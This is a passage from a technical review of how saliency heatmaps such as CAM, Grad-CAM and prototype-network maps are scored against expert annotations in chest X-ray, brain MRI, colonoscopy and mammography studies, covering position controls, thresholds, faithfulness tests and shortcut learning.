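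Nodules show the opposite pattern. Grad-CAM located only 13% of them, but in each training run the map's box located seven to ten nodules that the control missed, while the control located none that the box missed. This is evidence that the map responds to something in the image, despite the low score. But nodules don't count as a win by intersection over the predicted box, because one of the three runs narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing seven findings.

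The counts are probably too low, because choosing the strongest control after seeing the results makes the test stricter than necessary. In simulations where the map had no real advantage, Qiu found that it passed the test about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 2% with a control chosen in advance. The map may still locate a finding slightly better than chance even if it didn't pass the test for that finding.

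The second test used CheXlocalize, whose outlines were converted to 2,744 boxes on 584 images. Measured by intersection over the predicted box, Grad-CAM's average accuracy was 0.0088 lower than its controls' (about 0.598 against 0.606). This gap is smaller than the variation between training runs (0.0155), so it isn't evidence that Grad-CAM was worse than a misplaced box, but the test gave no sign that it was better on average. CAM was 0.047 above its controls. Each method beat its controls on two of eight findings by this measure and on three by IoU.

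Qiu also tested a map made without any disease labels. A network trained on unlabelled X-rays compares each patch of an image with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and measures the distance to the closest match. The map is bright where the X-ray looks unusual and is the same for every finding. Its IoU-based accuracy was 0.504, between CAM's and Grad-CAM's. A map can therefore score in the usual range without information about which finding to locate, although there were too few boxes to show that the three methods are equally good.

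### How radiologists do on the same test

If radiologists couldn't beat the controls either, the poor results for heatmaps would mean only that the test was too hard. CheXlocalize makes it possible to check, because two separate groups of radiologists outlined the same findings. Qiu treated one group's outlines as predictions, scored them against the other group's, and made controls by moving the predicted boxes:

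| Outlines treated as predictions | Box drawn around | Wins, intersection over the predicted box | Wins, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark group (three radiologists) | Each separate region | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reference group (two radiologists) | Each separate region | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Benchmark group | All regions together | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Reference group | All regions together | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

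The range runs from four to seven mainly because the two groups drew outlines of different sizes. The benchmark group's typical outline covered only 68% of the area of the reference group's outline for the same finding. When the smaller outlines are the predictions, the controls are also small and easily miss the large targets, so the radiologists often score higher than the controls. When the groups are swapped, the controls are large and often overlap their targets by chance, so the radiologists score higher less often. Both directions use the same annotations, and neither is more correct.

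The choice of overlap measure also affects whether a box passes. At a threshold of 0.1, a small misplaced box with a tenth of its area on the finding passes if the overlap is divided by the area of the predicted box, but may fail by intersection over union (IoU).

On CheXlocalize, the standard heatmaps beat their controls on two or three findings, and the radiologists beat theirs on at least four. The heatmaps fall short, but the realistic target is four to seven findings rather than all of them. The radiologists also had a somewhat easier test, because Qiu used only the 1,294 cases that both groups had marked, which excludes cases where they disagreed about whether there was anything to outline.

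### Thresholds and box size

The threshold decides how large the boxes are, and changing it can alter a score as much as changing the method does. Qiu varied it for DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14. The table shows the share of all 984 boxes located, so the figures differ a little from the averages over findings:

| Map | Threshold (fraction of the map's range) | Median box area, relative to the expert's | Located at IoU 0.1 | Located at IoU 0.25 | Located at IoU 0.5 |
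|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.50 | 5.92 | 0.527 | 0.305 | 0.141 |
| CAM | 0.70 | 2.09 | 0.588 | 0.373 | 0.071 |
| CAM | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.586 | 0.359 | 0.059 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.80 | 0.569 | 0.353 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.073 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.578 | 0.354 | 0.053 |

No single threshold is best for every IoU requirement. Raising CAM's threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 locates more findings when the required IoU is 0.1, but halves the number located when it is 0.5. The boxes that reach an IoU of 0.5 are probably mostly around large findings such as the heart, and a higher threshold makes those boxes too small.

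In the table, CAM and Grad-CAM also seem to differ mostly in box size. At the usual threshold of 0.50, Grad-CAM is ahead by 0.042 at an IoU of 0.1. When the boxes are about the same size (with thresholds of 0.75 for CAM and 0.65 for Grad-CAM), CAM is ahead by 0.007. This makes sense because the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, and with that design the two methods use the same weights.

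If the CAM and Grad-CAM maps both come from the last convolutional layer, the only real difference is that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. This changes which pixels pass a threshold set halfway between a map's minimum and maximum. If the CAM values run from −0.6 to 1, the threshold is 0.2. The Grad-CAM values then run from 0 to 1, so the threshold rises to 0.5 and fewer pixels pass. A reader who saw only this comparison might conclude that gradients had improved localisation.

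Choe and colleagues describe the same problem in photographs. Several methods that followed CAM spread the map over more of the object, which changes the bounding box drawn at a fixed threshold. With the best threshold for each method, their boxes were hardly better than CAM's.

They therefore recommend measures that don't depend on a fixed threshold, such as the share of objects located at each method's best threshold. They allow a method's other settings to be chosen using a small set of annotated images that aren't used in the final score. But a simple localiser trained on those few images scored 75.7 on average, compared with 63.8 for CAM, so anyone with expert boxes to spare for tuning might do better to train on them.

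Choe and colleagues prove that sometimes no threshold can separate the target from the rest of the image. Suppose a map gave every patch its true probability of coming from an image with a pneumothorax. Because chest drains are common in these patients, the drain might get 0.9, the rim of air 0.6 and healthy lung 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 keeps both the drain and the air, and raising it to 0.7 removes the air but not the drain, so no threshold keeps the air alone. They suggest changing the training data, which here would mean adding X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax.

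### A comparison that changes sign

Box size can determine which of two methods scores higher. Qiu proposes PACE (population anomaly and class evidence), which multiplies a CAM map by the map made without disease labels. The product is bright only where both maps are fairly bright, so its boxes tend to be small. On CheXlocalize, the median PACE box had 0.76 times the area of the expert's box, while the median CAM box had 3.56 times the area.

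With the usual threshold for both methods, CAM located more findings than PACE at an IoU of 0.1, with a difference of 0.056. An IoU of 0.1 is lenient towards large boxes, since a box 3.56 times the target's size passes easily if it contains the target. When Qiu adjusted the thresholds to make the boxes similar in size, PACE was ahead by 0.013, which is not significant.

The ranking also reversed on ChestX-ray14 with a required IoU of 0.5. CAM led by 0.043 at the usual threshold, but PACE led by 0.038 when the boxes were of equal size. Neither comparison is clearly better, because the usual threshold is arbitrary and matching the sizes meant choosing thresholds with the same expert boxes used for scoring.

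### Turning bright pixels into a box

The rule for drawing the box matters little for some maps and a great deal for others. Qiu compared three rules on ChestX-ray14, keeping the threshold at 0.50 and requiring an IoU of 0.1:

| Map | Largest bright region | Region containing the peak | All bright pixels | Difference between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.527 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.021 |
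| Grad-CAM | 0.569 | 0.561 | 0.557 | 0.012 |
| PACE | 0.636 | 0.420 | 0.440 | 0.216 |

PACE ranks first under the conventional rule and last under the other two, apparently because its maps break into separate pieces. The typical PACE box around all bright pixels was 4.74 times as large as the box around the largest region, compared with 1.31 times for CAM and 1.44 for Grad-CAM. Across thirteen kinds of map, more fragmented maps were also more sensitive to the choice of rule, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But most of the thirteen were variations on the same few maps, which weakens this evidence.

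Raising the threshold can also enlarge the boxes of fragmented maps, even though it removes pixels. When Qiu raised PACE's threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, 58% of the measurable boxes grew, probably because the largest region had split and a region elsewhere had become the largest.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* draws a box around every bright region, instead of only the largest, and scores the box that best fits the expert's. Fragmented maps score higher this way because any of their boxes can match, but a doctor without an expert box for comparison couldn't tell which one was right.

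### What these results leave open

This evidence comes largely from one single-author study and needs replication. Qiu also chose PACE's main settings, including the threshold and the box rule, using the same 984 boxes later used to score it. This is a good reason to distrust PACE's lead on ChestX-ray14, but it matters much less for the results on CAM and Grad-CAM, standard methods that Qiu did not help design.

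Qiu also never varied the labels. The map made without labels shows that a similar score is possible without learning any disease, but it doesn't show what CAM's own score depends on. One could test this by training the same network several times, shuffling a larger share of the labels each time. If the overlap with expert boxes hardly fell, the score would depend little on what the network had learned about each finding.

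Beating a position control rules out a fixed guess, but the map may still highlight a shortcut instead of the lesion. For example, a map that highlights chest drains will change from patient to patient and often land near the air, so it could easily beat a centred box. Losing to a control doesn't prove that the network didn't use the lesion either, especially with only 79 to 180 boxes per finding.

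### What a score should come with

Qiu lists several details that papers should state. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a localisation score is comparable with another only if the paper reports:

- how it scaled the map, which threshold it used, and how large the resulting boxes were relative to the expert's
- how it turned bright pixels into a box
- which overlap measure it used and how much overlap it required
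- how position controls scored on each finding
- which images and boxes it used, and whether it chose any settings with those same boxes

The list of images can differ between sources. *ChestX-ray8* describes 1,600 boxes on 983 images, but the public release has 984 boxes on 880 images. Papers on ChestX-ray14 also fall into two groups that don't cite each other. Both give the same split sizes, but one reports mean classification AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.828 and the other 0.849 to 0.870. Qiu warns against comparing results between the two groups.

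Studies should report the average overlap alongside the share of findings located. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that if the required IoU is 50%, boxes with IoUs of 49.9% and 1% both count as complete failures.

To settle how much of a Grad-CAM score comes from finding the lesion, researchers would need a new set of expert masks that nobody sees until the map, threshold and box rule are fixed. At least two readers should outline every image, so that radiologists can be scored the same way. If Grad-CAM scored higher than its controls on nearly all the findings where radiologists scored higher than theirs, across several networks and hospitals, position could no longer explain most of its success. If it still did so on only two or three findings, an average score would be poor evidence that the maps locate disease. For pneumothorax,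 the test would have to use patients without a chest drain.

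## Whether localisation and faithfulness rise together

If a heatmap scores higher than its position controls, it reflects something in the image, but the classifier may not rely on the regions it highlights. If heatmaps that agreed better with expert masks usually described the classifier better too, researchers could use the masks as an easier substitute for faithfulness tests.

Whether localisation and faithfulness rise together depends on what the classifier learned, which is usually unknown. A more faithful map will lie closer to the radiologist's outline if the classifier relies on the outlined air, but usually further away if it relies on a chest drain.

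Few studies measure both. Qiu notes that claims about localisation on chest X-rays almost always rest on overlap alone.

### Training a network to give consistent maps

Akter and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI. They trained the baseline using only the labels. For the second version, they added Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which trains the network so that its Grad-CAM map transforms with the image. Flipping the scan from left to right, for example, should flip the map too. Neither version used tumour masks in training.

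For each scan, the software picks a random crop and flip and computes two maps. One is the map of the original scan, cropped and flipped afterwards. The other is the map of the scan that was cropped and flipped first. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity between the first map of scan i and the second map of scan j. The loss for scan i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

with τ = 0.5. Suppose a batch has three scans, and the first map of one scan has a similarity of 0.9 with its own counterpart and 0.5 and 0.4 with those of the other scans. The loss is 0.60. If the similarity with its own counterpart falls to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.91.

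The loss also rises when maps of different scans look alike, which penalises a network whose maps are bright in the same place on every scan. This may be part of why CGC moved the maps towards the tumours, which vary in position more than the rest of the head.

The experiment used 3,064 slices from 233 patients, with all of a patient's slices in the same one of five test groups. The averages were:

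| Measure | Baseline | CGC | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | CGC |
| Hit rate | 27.24% | 36.02% | CGC |
| Energy in mask | 11.17% | 18.01% | CGC |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | CGC |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Baseline |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

Agreement with the masks improved for all three tumour types, but the three faithfulness tests each gave a different result. These tests remove or restore the pixels or regions that a heatmap ranks highest. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not be interpreted as better faithfulness.

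The results support that warning, but they don't show that faithfulness stayed the same. The changes of 0.05 in insertion and deletion are smaller than the standard deviation between test groups (0.06 to 0.07). The study also used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. Akter and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from small differences.

Comparing two networks this way is also a problem because insertion and deletion scores depend on the network as well as the map. A network that stays confident when much of the slice is missing will have a larger area under both curves, whichever pixels its map ranks first. Here both areas rose by 0.05.

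The results for each tumour type fit this explanation. For meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, the insertion area fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and the deletion area from 0.69 to 0.41. For gliomas, which grow within the brain, the insertion area rose from 0.81 to 0.92. The overall deletion figure implies that the deletion area also rose for gliomas and pituitary tumours combined, from about 0.26 to about 0.41. CGC may simply have changed which tumour the network predicts when most of a slice is missing. Repeating the tests with the pixels in random order would show how much of the change is unrelated to the maps.

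### Predicting the tumour type without the tumour

The brain MRI collection has a further problem. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified its tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumours themselves. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.)

Wallis and Buvat suggest that the cue comes from how radiologists selected the slices. The collection contains single slices instead of whole scans. According to *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery*, 1,426 of them show gliomas, 930 pituitary tumours and 708 meningiomas, from three viewing directions. A slice that shows a tumour well must pass through it, so the choice of slice reveals roughly where the tumour is. The pituitary gland sits at the base of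 the brain, and a horizontal slice at that level shows different bone and tissue from one higher up. A network could learn to recognise the level instead of the tumour.

This makes the results for pituitary tumours hard to interpret. The baseline network classified about 95% of these slices correctly, but its map peaked on the tumour in 7.1% of them, and 3.2% of the map's total value lay inside the mask. If the network relied on the level of the slice, such a map could be faithful, and the rise in hit rate to 12.7% with CGC could mean that the map became less faithful. If the network relied on the tumour instead, the map was poor and CGC improved it slightly.

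The faithfulness tests don't settle whether localisation and faithfulness rise together. Of the three tumour types, pituitary tumours had the best baseline scores for deletion (0.07) and IROF (0.91) and the worst for insertion (0.43). A network that rarely classifies damaged slices as pituitary tumours would produce all three results, so the scores may be weak evidence of how faithful the heatmaps are.

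### Several maps of the same classifier

Comparing different maps of a single network avoids mistaking differences between networks for differences between maps. *endoExplain* compared five kinds of map from an EfficientNet-B0 trained to recognise polyps in colonoscopy. One of the five, XGrad-CAM, is a variant of Grad-CAM that gives more weight to gradients where the feature is active.

The main comparison covers 172 images with expert masks on which the classifier's recalibrated score was at least 0.90. To test faithfulness, the software replaced the brightest 20% of each map's pixels with the mean colour and recorded how far the logit fell:

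| Map or control | Peak outside the polyp | Energy in mask | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 0.686 | 1.69 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 0.482 | 1.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 0.277 | 0.80 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 0.282 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 0.213 | 0.67 |
| Centred spot | 47.1% | 0.341 | – |
| Random pixels | – | – | 1.91 |

Grad-CAM missed the polyp slightly more often than a spot in the centre of the image did, and Grad-CAM++ did significantly worse than Grad-CAM. HiResCAM's success can't be due to position alone, because it missed 6.5% of the small polyps while the centred spot missed 76.1%.

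On these images, the maps that agreed best with the masks also lowered the logit most. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.9, because only XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ swap places. Five maps are too few for firm conclusions, but this result suggests that agreement and faithfulness rise together.

The relation was weaker on all 1,000 images with masks. Eigen-CAM had the highest IoU, 0.269, but removing its brightest pixels raised the logit by 0.19 on average. HiResCAM was the only method for which removing the brightest pixels lowered the logit, by 0.32. The rank correlation between hit rate and fall in logit was still 0.7.

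The main reason to distrust the deletion scores is that deleting random pixels lowered the logit more than deleting any map's brightest pixels, both on the 172 images and on all 1,000. A fall in the logit therefore doesn't show that a map found what mattered. The control is also imperfect, because random deletion leaves specks all over the image, while deleting a heatmap's brightest pixels usually removes a few compact patches. A closer control would delete a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image, as position controls do for overlap.

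Of the classifier's 721 training images with polyps, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and stained with dye, but all 1,000 masks outline ordinary polyps. On the test set, the classifier recognised 98% of 149 dyed polyps but only two of six ordinary ones. All 18 false alarms were on dyed tissue at the edges of areas where polyps had been removed. The classifier probably relied partly on the dye, so it would have less evidence to use on ordinary polyps.

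The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is also suspicious, because the two methods should give the same map at the last convolutional layer of a standard EfficientNet-B0, which ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. The maps may have come from slightly different points in the network, or from software that handled them differently, since *endoExplain* took HiResCAM from a separate library. So the table is weak evidence that HiResCAM itself is the better method.

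The order does not hold for other networks either. *endoExplain* repeated the comparison on nine networks, using three designs with three random seeds each. On the same 172 images, Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp in 10.5% to 93.0% of cases, depending on the network. HiResCAM's peak missed it in 2.3% to 65.7%, and Eigen-CAM's in 4.1% to 25.0%.

Qiu's chest X-ray study gives the clearest case of the two properties moving in opposite directions. Qiu hid each square of a 16×16 grid in turn, recorded the change in the class score, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each map. PACE is the map that multiplies CAM by a map made without disease labels. The correlations were:

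| Networks and X-rays | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ChestX-ray14 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-50, ChestX-ray14 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, ChestX-ray14 | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.145 |
| CheXpert-trained networks, CheXlocalize | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.139 |

For DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14, the order by overlap was the reverse. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, PACE located 59.8% of findings, Grad-CAM 53.3% and CAM 48.4%, averaged over the eight types of finding.

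PACE's low correlation is not surprising, because half of the map comes from a second network that the classifier never uses. PACE's results show that adding outside information can improve overlap while making a map less faithful, but not that this happens when both maps come from the classifier alone.

The reversal between CAM and Grad-CAM has more mundane causes. Most of the difference in overlap disappears when the boxes are the same size. The difference in correlation probably arises because Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero. This erases their order, which affects a rank correlation computed over the whole image.

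### How to read a correlation of 0.2

In these networks, CAM gives each cell's exact contribution to the logit, yet its correlation with occlusion is only 0.22. A low correlation with occlusion therefore doesn't by itself show that a map is wrong.

Part of the mismatch comes from the occlusion test itself, since neighbouring squares can carry the same evidence and most squares have almost no effect. A useful check would be to correlate two occlusion maps of the same image made with different fills or grids. If their correlation were only 0.3, CAM's 0.22 would be fairly good by comparison.

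The relation is also fairly consistent. On CheXlocalize, the correlation was positive for 90.8% of boxes with CAM and 86.0% with Grad-CAM.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, gave a different result. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared these models' attention maps, which show how strongly the model draws on each image patch as it answers, with occlusion maps on a 16×16 or 8×8 grid. Three of the models were versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google. One was the original, and the other two had extra training to make their answers consistent when a question was reworded:

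| MedGemma version | Hit rate (CheXlocalize) | Correlation with occlusion (PadChest) | Correlation with occlusion (VinDr-CXR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.2% | −0.098 | 0.061 |
| Extra training, five layers | 21.0% | −0.050 | 0.061 |
| Extra training, all layers | 42.9% | −0.168 | 0.053 |

The hit rate rose sixfold from the first version to the last, but the attention maps matched the occlusion maps no better. This is more direct evidence than Qiu's that localisation can improve when faithfulness does not, because these maps don't mix in a second network. But the hit rates and correlations come from different sets of X-rays, and the correlation changed sign between PadChest and VinDr-CXR.

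Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, also had a negative correlation on PadChest (−0.117), while LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive one (0.137). However, LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost nothing for the occlusion map to measure.

These results concern attention maps, so they aren't evidence against Grad-CAM. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested Grad-CAM on two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, and on both its maps matched the expert masks significantly better than shuffled maps did. On the DenseNet-121, restoring pixels in the Grad-CAM map's order gave an insertion area of 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order, a small but statistically significant advantage.

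Qiu cites their paper for correlations of 0.209 and 0.170 between Grad-CAM and occlusion, close to Qiu's own figures. But in that paper, 0.209 is the share of the DenseNet map's total value that falls inside the expert masks. So the evidence that Grad-CAM correlates positively with occlusion comes from Qiu's measurements, without the independent confirmation Qiu describes.

### Faithfulness tests that disagree

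The question is hard to answer partly because faithfulness tests often disagree with one another. In Qiu's study, PACE had the worst deletion score of the three maps on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, and CAM and Grad-CAM swapped ranks between those two networks. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, however, PACE significantly beat Grad-CAM. The occlusion test, by contrast, ranked the three maps in the same order every time.

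Sadanandan and Behzadan found an even larger disagreement. On the three MedGemma versions, the correlation between RISE and occlusion maps was about 0.01, although both methods hide parts of the image. The models barely responded to RISE's random masks, which left the RISE maps almost uniform.

Passing a randomisation test, which changes the network's weights, does not guarantee faithfulness either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the standard randomisation tests, yet it highlighted parts of the image that their specially built network could not use. In the study by Arun and colleagues, XRAI had the best localisation of any saliency method but failed a randomisation test. All eight methods failed at least one of that study's criteria.

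If two faithfulness tests rank the same heatmaps differently, a ranking by agreement with expert masks can't match both. A low correlation between localisation and a single faithfulness score may therefore be due more to the choice of test than to the heatmaps.

### Planting a shortcut

The disagreement would matter less if researchers knew in advance what a classifier relied on. They can arrange this by planting a shortcut in the training images, then check whether the heatmap highlights it.

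*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with everyday images. Images of cars had a white 5×5 square in the corner, and the network learned to use it. On test images with the square, Grad-CAM's peak fell on it every time, and a plain gradient map's peak did so 96% of the time.

The peaks also fell in that corner on 92% of unmarked images for Grad-CAM and 56% for the gradient map. The textbook treats this as a sign that the network still relies on the marker internally. It could mean that the network checks the corner on every image, but it also means that a bright corner hardly distinguishes marked images from unmarked ones. A Grad-CAM map that was always bright in that corner would have scored 100% on the marked images too.

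Medical studies have come close to this design by changing a suspected shortcut. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports on wrist X-rays with printed labels. Heatmaps highlighted the labels when networks were trained on the original images, and the bones when networks were trained with the labels covered. The maps therefore changed in the right direction after a known change in the training data.

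*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (2025) varied how software prepared brain scans. Removing the skull from the images improved classification, apparently by leading the network to rely on brain volume. Brain volume is a recognised sign of Alzheimer’s, so a heatmap that followed the brain’s outline could look sensible to a doctor even though the preparation had produced the cue.

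Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) address the question most directly in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, which tests whether explanation methods can identify spurious correlations. They point out that accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data may not reveal such correlations. The earlier X-ray experiment by Viviano and colleagues also had a known shortcut, the direction of the X-ray view, but view direction has no single location for a map to highlight.

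A study of whether agreement with experts predicts faithfulness would need expert masks and a planted shortcut in the same images. Researchers could add an artificial mark to chest X-rays with outlined pneumothoraces. The mark should be about the size of a typical lesion, so that it isn't too small for coarse maps to show, and its position should vary at random, so that a map with a fixed bright spot can't score well.

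They would then train one set of networks on images where the mark appears only with a pneumothorax, and another set on images where it appears equally often with and without one. Adding and removing the mark would confirm which networks rely on it. The second set serves as a control, because a map can highlight a conspicuous mark that the network ignores.

Each explanation method would get two scores, one for how well it matches the radiologists' outlines on networks that ignore the mark, and one for how well it finds the mark on networks that rely on it. If the methods ranked in much the same order on both scores, across several network designs and seeds, expert masks would be a reasonable way to choose a faithful method. If the rankings were unrelated, a high score against expert masks would be little help in predicting how a method behaves when a classifier has learned to use the wrong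 feature.

Researchers can also test an unaltered classifier, without using a heatmap, by hiding the region the expert marked. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, and compared the effect of hiding the radiologist's box with that of hiding a random box of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the radiologist's box changed the strength of the model's answer by 0.568 more than hiding the random box did. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, and its confidence interval included zero. If the test shows that a model depends on the outlined finding, a heatmap that misses the outline is probably wrong. If the test doesn't show this, a heatmap that matches the outline deserves more suspicion.

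## Whether Grad-CAM and prototype maps can be compared on the same masks

In two studies that scored maps from prototype networks and Grad-CAM against expert masks, the best prototype network scored far higher than Grad-CAM. But the maps came from different networks, and in one study those networks were also trained differently. A higher score could therefore come from a better map, a network that relies more on the lesion, or a way of processing maps that happens to favor one method.

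### Activation precision on breast masses

Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL, their prototype network for the margins of breast masses, with a ProtoPNet and an ordinary VGG-16. Their measure, activation precision, is the share of a map's highest 5% of values that fall inside the area a radiologist marked:

activation precision = |R ∩ M| / |R|

Here R is the top 5% of pixels and M is the expert mask. In an image of 10,000 pixels, R has 500 pixels, and a map with 400 of them inside the mask scores 0.8. The score covers every prototype of the correct margin type for the prototype networks, and uses the Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ map for the correct margin type for the VGG-16.

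Barnett and colleagues chose this measure over IoU because a prototype may respond to a few spikes on one part of the margin, and IoU would penalise it for missing the rest. Keeping 5% of every map also prevents a method from scoring higher by highlighting a smaller area.

They scored each map against the whole mass (lesion scale) and against only the parts of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant (fine scale). The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

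| Network and map | Lesion scale | Fine scale |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL, prototype maps | 0.94 (0.92–0.97) | 0.41 (0.39–0.45) |
| ProtoPNet, prototype maps | 0.51 (0.34–0.68) | 0.24 (0.17–0.31) |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.45 (0.37–0.54) | 0.21 (0.05–0.43) |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 (0.44–0.61) | 0.24 (0.08–0.45) |

IAIA-BL scores far higher than the others at lesion scale, but it was the only network trained on expert annotations. ProtoPNet, trained only on the labels, did no better than Grad-CAM++. ProtoPNet also pools the similarities differently from IAIA-BL, so comparing the two doesn't fully isolate the effect of the annotations. Still, the result suggests that the annotations account for most of IAIA-BL's lead and that prototypes alone add little.

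An ordinary classifier such as VGG-16 can learn from expert outlines if its training objective includes a suitable penalty, although Barnett and colleagues say it has no native way to use their fine annotations. GradMask, which Viviano and colleagues tried on chest X-rays, is one such penalty. A penalty on the Grad-CAM map would be even closer to what IAIA-BL does. A fair comparison would train both networks with the annotations or both without them.

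### Cropped images and whole images

IAIA-BL also has an easier task than most networks in this field, because its input is a crop around the mass instead of a whole mammogram. If a mass fills 45% of the crop, pixels chosen at random will score 0.45 on average, the same as Grad-CAM in the table. Barnett and colleagues didn't include a random or centred control, so it isn't clear how far above chance the three lower scores are.

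Every network in the study used the same crop, so the crop doesn't explain why IAIA-BL came first. But because of the crop, 0.94 is a poor guide to how prototypes would perform on a whole image, which contains much more for them to match.

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) trained three prototype networks on whole mammograms. They counted a prototype as relevant if the matching patch contained the centre of a lesion in at least one of the ten training images that matched it best. Only 28% to 36% of the prototypes passed this lenient test. Others matched normal tissue, black background or the edge of the breast, and on one dataset a ProtoPNet had several near-identical prototypes of the chest muscle. Cropping the image around the mass removes most of these regions.

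### Brain tumours and a fixed threshold

Wei and colleagues made a more even comparison for MProtoNet, their prototype network for brain tumours. The ordinary network and the prototype networks had the same early layers and the same five test groups, and none was trained with tumour masks. The ordinary network ended in global average pooling and one linear layer, which suits Grad-CAM better than the fully connected layers of a VGG-16 do.

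The comparison includes XProtoNet, an earlier network for chest X-rays that learns an attention map for each prototype. MProtoNet adds soft masking and the online-CAM loss to this design. The deletion score is the normalised area under the deletion curve, so lower is better:

| Network and map | Balanced accuracy | Activation precision | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Grad-CAM | 0.865 | 0.099 | 0.112 |
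| ProtoPNet | 0.868 | 0.007 | 0.609 |
| XProtoNet | 0.870 | 0.203 | 0.170 |
| MProtoNet with soft masking only | 0.868 | 0.568 | 0.150 |
| MProtoNet with online-CAM loss only | 0.865 | 0.204 | 0.103 |
| Full MProtoNet | 0.858 | 0.713 | 0.079 |

MProtoNet's precision is about seven times Grad-CAM's, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance. The evidence that its maps are more faithful is much weaker, because its deletion score is 0.033 lower than Grad-CAM's but the standard deviations across the test groups are 0.034 and 0.049. Wei and colleagues report significance tests only against XProtoNet.

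Grad-CAM also had a better deletion score than XProtoNet but a lower precision, so which of them looks better depends on the measure.

The precision scores depend on how the software selects pixels. Wei and colleagues use the name "activation precision", but they average the maps of all 15 prototypes of the correct class and keep every value above 0.5, rather than keeping 5% of each map. The size of the region can therefore vary between networks. A sharper map will usually have fewer pixels above 0.5, and missing most of the tumour doesn't lower its precision.

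Soft masking sharpens each map, but it would not change which cells of a single map pass the 0.5 threshold, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged and keeps the values in the same order. It can change which cells pass when several maps are averaged. Suppose three prototypes have attention values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 in a cell of healthy brain. Their average is 0.53, so the cell passes. Soft masking changes the values to 0.98, 0.12 and 0.27, which average 0.46, so the cell no longer passes.

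Training with soft masking may also have changed which image regions the networks relied on, so this arithmetic may not explain the whole gain. But soft masking raised precision from 0.203 to 0.568 and hardly changed the deletion score (0.170 to 0.150, p = 0.65). Most of the precision gain may therefore come from tidier maps rather than from maps that describe the network better. Scoring the same share of every map would show how much of the gain remains.

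### Two networks may use different evidence

Even with the same images, layers and threshold, an ordinary network and a prototype network may learn to rely on different evidence. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a VGG-16 that predicts malignancy might infer the patient's age from the density of the normal breast tissue. A Grad-CAM map that highlighted this tissue would correctly show what the network used but would score badly against a mask of the mass. A prototype network restricted to the margin would score better because it uses different evidence.

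Barnett and colleagues conclude from the low scores that the VGG-16 and ProtoPNet use information from outside the lesion and should not be used in practice. For the VGG-16, this conclusion depends on Grad-CAM being accurate, but the VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, and in such networks Grad-CAM can highlight areas that the network does not use.

In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), Amorim, Abreu and colleagues used a ProtoPNet's maps as the standard for judging post-hoc maps. They reasoned that a built-in explanation is more faithful, so a post-hoc map that resembles it is probably more faithful too. Hou and colleagues likewise describe built-in explanations as aligned with the model's own decision process. But even if that is true, a ProtoPNet's map is faithful only to the ProtoPNet and doesn't show what another network uses.

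Amorim and colleagues trained three ordinary networks and three ProtoPNets on PatchCamelyon, a collection of 327,680 small microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contain cancer. They then used ten similarity measures to compare eight kinds of post-hoc map with the ProtoPNet maps. They did not include Grad-CAM or score any of the maps against expert masks, so their results don't show whether Grad-CAM or prototype maps locate cancer better.

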